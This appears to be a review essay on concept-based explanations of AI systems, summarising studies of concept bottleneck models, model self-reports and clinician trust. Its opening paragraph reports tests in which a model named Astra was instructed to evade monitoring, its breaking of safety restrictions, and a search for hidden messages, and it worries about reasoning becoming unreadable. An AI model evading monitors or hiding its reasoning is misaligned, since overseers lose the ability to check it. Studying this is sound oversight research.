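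Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do but not what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and it found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. The overview gives no figures for the decline, so outsiders can't tell how large it is. Still, a developer has little reason to exaggerate such a problem, and OpenAI itself calls for ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning.

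The trend could continue for technical reasons. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes a word (Fortune, 2026). The experts Fortune cites were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until people could no longer read any of the steps.

### Training a model to describe activations

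If untrained reports are unreliable, researchers can train a model to give better ones. Lederman and Mahowald cite Plunkett and colleagues (2025), Li and colleagues (2025) and Rivera and Africa (2026), who trained models to report their internal states. The injection experiment suggests a way to do this and check the result. An engineer knows which concept she has injected, so she can reward the model for naming it, then test the model on concepts left out of training. To rule out the "bread" effect, she should stop the injection before the model answers.

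A harder check is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Lederman and Mahowald describe an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which it did, even though the second model had trained on records of the first model's behaviour. If the two had done equally well, the first model's predictions could have come from general knowledge about how such models behave. Its advantage suggests that it drew on something the records didn't contain, but a model can predict its behaviour without knowing the cause. To test whether the model has identified the cause, the engineer has to change the activations named in its description and see whether the behaviour changes, as with "spider" and "ant".

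Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and the improvement largely disappeared when they removed the related word directions. This effect is useful for shaping a model, but an engineer who trains the robot to say "I brake on wet floors" may cause it to start doing so. She would need to compare its braking before and after the training to detect the change.

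A language model would give the hospital a way to instruct the robot without a list of concepts, and a large vocabulary whose everyday words probably cover much the same cases for people and the machine. The engineer would still have to test "wet" on new floors and check whether the braking depends on it. A language model's fluency also makes it harder to notice when a word is missing. The explanation system of Sreedharan and colleagues reports a missing word when it runs out of candidates, but a language model asked about the robot's mixture of glare, width and distance will probably just answer "the floor looked slippery".

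## Do people understand and decide better with extracted concepts?

Liking an explanation, predicting the system, making better decisions and correcting errors are separate outcomes, and experiments often find a gain in one without the others. For example, if the robot's language model produces the explanation "the floor looked slippery", the supervisor may be satisfied but still unable to predict where the robot will brake next, decide when to overrule it, or correct it when it misclassifies polish as water.

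*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems that read medical images. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, and two had mixed or null results. About 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias, often because they involved few clinicians. Most of the 51 studies tested heatmaps or similar methods, while six tested concepts and one tested rules, so there is little evidence on concepts or rules.

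### Liking the explanation

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model, a network that bases its decisions on named concepts. Here the concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Some players saw only the recommended move, while others also saw the concepts. All players then rated the system's explanations. With the more accurate of two networks, players who saw the concepts gave an average rating of 0.78 out of 1. Those given no explanation still gave 0.74, so a high rating is weak evidence that an explanation was useful.

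People prefer concepts when they can compare them with alternatives. Nearly all the students in the study by Sreedharan and colleagues preferred being told which precondition was missing to being told only that a plan had failed, and Ud Din and colleagues describe two studies in which clinicians preferred concepts to heatmaps. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that dermatologists reported more confidence and trust when a system named the features behind its diagnosis. But what people report may differ from what they do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but still relied on it.

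People also want a limited number of concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) let 125 online workers choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Charts showed the workers how much more of the network's behaviour the longer explanations covered, but 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Methods at the time used hundreds of concepts, and some used more than a thousand.

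### Predicting what the system will do

The same workers also had to predict the output of a network that classifies scenes. Each concept in an explanation had a weight. For example, a bed might add 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table might subtract 1.5. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photo, and the program added up the weights for four possible scenes. They then picked the scene they thought was the network's answer. A comparison group saw example images instead of concepts.

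| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Both kinds of explanation helped, since guessing would be right 25% of the time. But concepts had little or no advantage over examples and took longer. The figures for concepts are based on the assumption that participants always picked the scene with the most points.

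Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photos for which the official concept labels led to the network's actual answer, so anyone who ticked the same concepts as the labels would have scored 100%. Participants fell 35 percentage points short because they overlooked objects or applied the concept words differently from the people who had labelled the photos. A correct explanation could therefore fail because readers understood its terms differently.

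### Deciding with its help

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran the largest of these tests, with 705 people without special training. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 had to tell two species of sparrow apart. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support, with six concepts such as "time pressure" or "striped chest".

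| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Each person saw eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong, so anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 80%. People who saw concepts did not score significantly higher overall than people who saw only the model's answer in either task. In the sparrow task, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, but their lead over the answer-only group could easily be due to chance.

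The most encouraging result is that participants who saw the concepts were right on 68% of the emails that the model misclassified, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. This suggests that a list of concepts can give people a reason to doubt a wrong answer, although the difference was only just significant.

Professionals have shown a small benefit too. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose the same 16 images of moles and melanomas twice, first with an AI system's diagnosis and then with its diagnosis and an explanation in dermatological terms. Balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. That is less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist, and 34 of them improved while 20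 got worse. Because the explanations always came in the second round, a second look at the images may account for some of the gain.

Other trials with clinicians suggest that most of the benefit comes from the model's prediction rather than its explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. On their own they were off by 23.5 days on average. Seeing the model's estimate reduced the error to 15.7 days, and adding an explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not significant. Ud Din and colleagues report a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps.

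Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians became more confident, but not significantly more accurate, when using a system that showed which patient data mattered. Researchers often can't tell why such a system helped or failed, because they rarely measure clinicians' performance, their attitudes and whether they followed the advice in the same study. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured all three.

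### Correcting the concepts

Researchers usually test corrections to a bottleneck model's concepts without users. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a "human intervention" test in which a program raised the score of every concept that the data set listed as present. Accuracy on bird species rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. The test shows what a user could achieve by making every one of these corrections and always agreeing with the labels.

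Real users correct much less. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, participants changed only 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong, and 5% of those it had got right. They could tell the two apart fairly well. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed at least one concept, and 79% when they had changed none. With emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" are harder to judge, changing a concept made no significant difference to accuracy.

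About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the rest of the sparrow group was 86% accurate, significantly above the 79% of those who saw only the answer. They conclude that active use of the concepts matters. But after the exclusion, the groups being compared are no longer random, because people who bother to correct a concept may also look more carefully at the bird. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion brought no improvement with emails. That makes self-selection less likely to be the whole explanation, though careful looking may help more with birds than with emails.

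Furby and colleagues also let 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology correct a network's concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Seven made 93 changes, but only 14 of these altered the network's diagnosis. The doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. In most groups across both studies, the changes made the concepts more accurate, but the network's final answers stayed about the same or got worse. The main exception was the less accurate Blackjack network, whose moves improved in some cases.

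Furby and colleagues suspect that the networks rely on different concepts from people. Leakage could produce the same result, because correcting a concept's value also erases any hidden information that the network has learned to use. Bogani and colleagues trained the second part of their models separately, on the true concept values, so corrected values matched the kind of input it was trained on.

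### When a familiar word misleads

Suppose a robot brakes whenever its "wet floor" detector fires, but the detector really responds to glare. Of 100 corridors, 40 are wet and shiny, 10 are wet but dull, 20 are dry and shiny, and 30 are dry and dull. The supervisor takes the label literally, so she expects the robot to brake in the 50 wet corridors, which a label like "C17" would not have led her to expect. She is right about 70 corridors, often enough to keep believing the label. But she won't expect the robot to brake in the 20 dry, shiny corridors or to drive at full speed onto the 10 wet, dull floors.

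Real detectors have this problem. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* shows a picture that the model classified as a barbershop because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" was strongly active, although no such sign was visible. Sometimes the training labels cause the error. Bogani and colleagues point out that a widely used collection of bird photos assigns features to whole species, so a bird seen from behind can be labelled "striped breast". A detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise the species instead of the stripes. Bogani and colleagues chose only photos in which every concept was visible, so their participants had an easier task than many real users would.

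The choice of example photos also changes what a label refers to. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene network with two collections of labelled photos. The main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, but "plaything" and "road" with the other. They also computed two concept vectors for each of 32 words, one from each collection. Both vectors usually detected the concept well in the photos they were computed from, yet the average cosine similarity between them was below 0.1, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions. If the hospital's engineer took her photos of wet floors in a different building, she might get a different vector for the same words.

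An explanation can also look sensible but have the network's process backwards. One method explained "bathroom" by concepts such as "toilet" and "shower", as a person might. But when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well networks recognise each concept, the networks scored 43.3 for bathrooms, 39.9 for toilets and 18.8 for showers. Since the networks recognise bathrooms better than showers, they probably don't identify a bathroom by its shower.

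Several experiments show people accepting wrong outputs that came with a readable explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians received decision trees and importance scores for each input, and accepted 86% of the outputs that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

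These results fit the worry about familiar words, but none of the experiments gave one group the words "wet floor" and another group a neutral code for the same detector. That comparison would show how much of the misplaced trust comes from the wording and how much from having any explanation at all.

### Examples, confidence and shorter lists

One remedy is to show people examples that activate a detector, so they can see what it responds to. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people draw the right conclusion from such examples. Their 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged from pictures whether people near railway tracks were in danger. They saw five pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar to the original. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was probably relying on the background, which has nothing to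 do with danger.

An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could be a bad sign. They still gave the AI 55.0 points out of 100 when the backgrounds were the same and 53.6 when they varied, not a significant difference. Only five of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. Müller and Klausing note that people in earlier studies detected such flaws when the pictures isolated the irrelevant feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For the robot, pairs of frames that differ in one respect would probably work better than a gallery of typical frames. An engineer could show the supervisor a wet, dull floor where the detector doesn't fire next to a dry, polished one where it does.

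Showing people a system's confidence has mixed effects. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 health professionals assess breast cancer cases. The professionals trusted the system less and took longer to make a diagnosis when it showed low confidence. When it showed high confidence, they trusted it more, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. Explaining why a system is uncertain may not help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such explanations changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

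Even an accurate confidence score may not show whether a label fits its detector, since the score usually describes the system's output. The supervisor would learn more from a note that only 32 of the last 100 "wet floor" detections were of wet floors.

Shorter lists save time and help people recognise the concepts in them. But in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people predicted the network's output about as well with 8 concepts as with 32. A short list may also leave out information the network uses, which encourages leakage in a bottleneck model.

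An interface can also give people reasons why the system might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, and proposes showing them when a user's trust is high. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the only two studies that found a clear safety benefit also included a safeguard against people agreeing too easily, and one of them presented contrasting arguments. When the robot's interface reports "the floor is wet", it could add that the detector has also fired on dry, polished floors this week.
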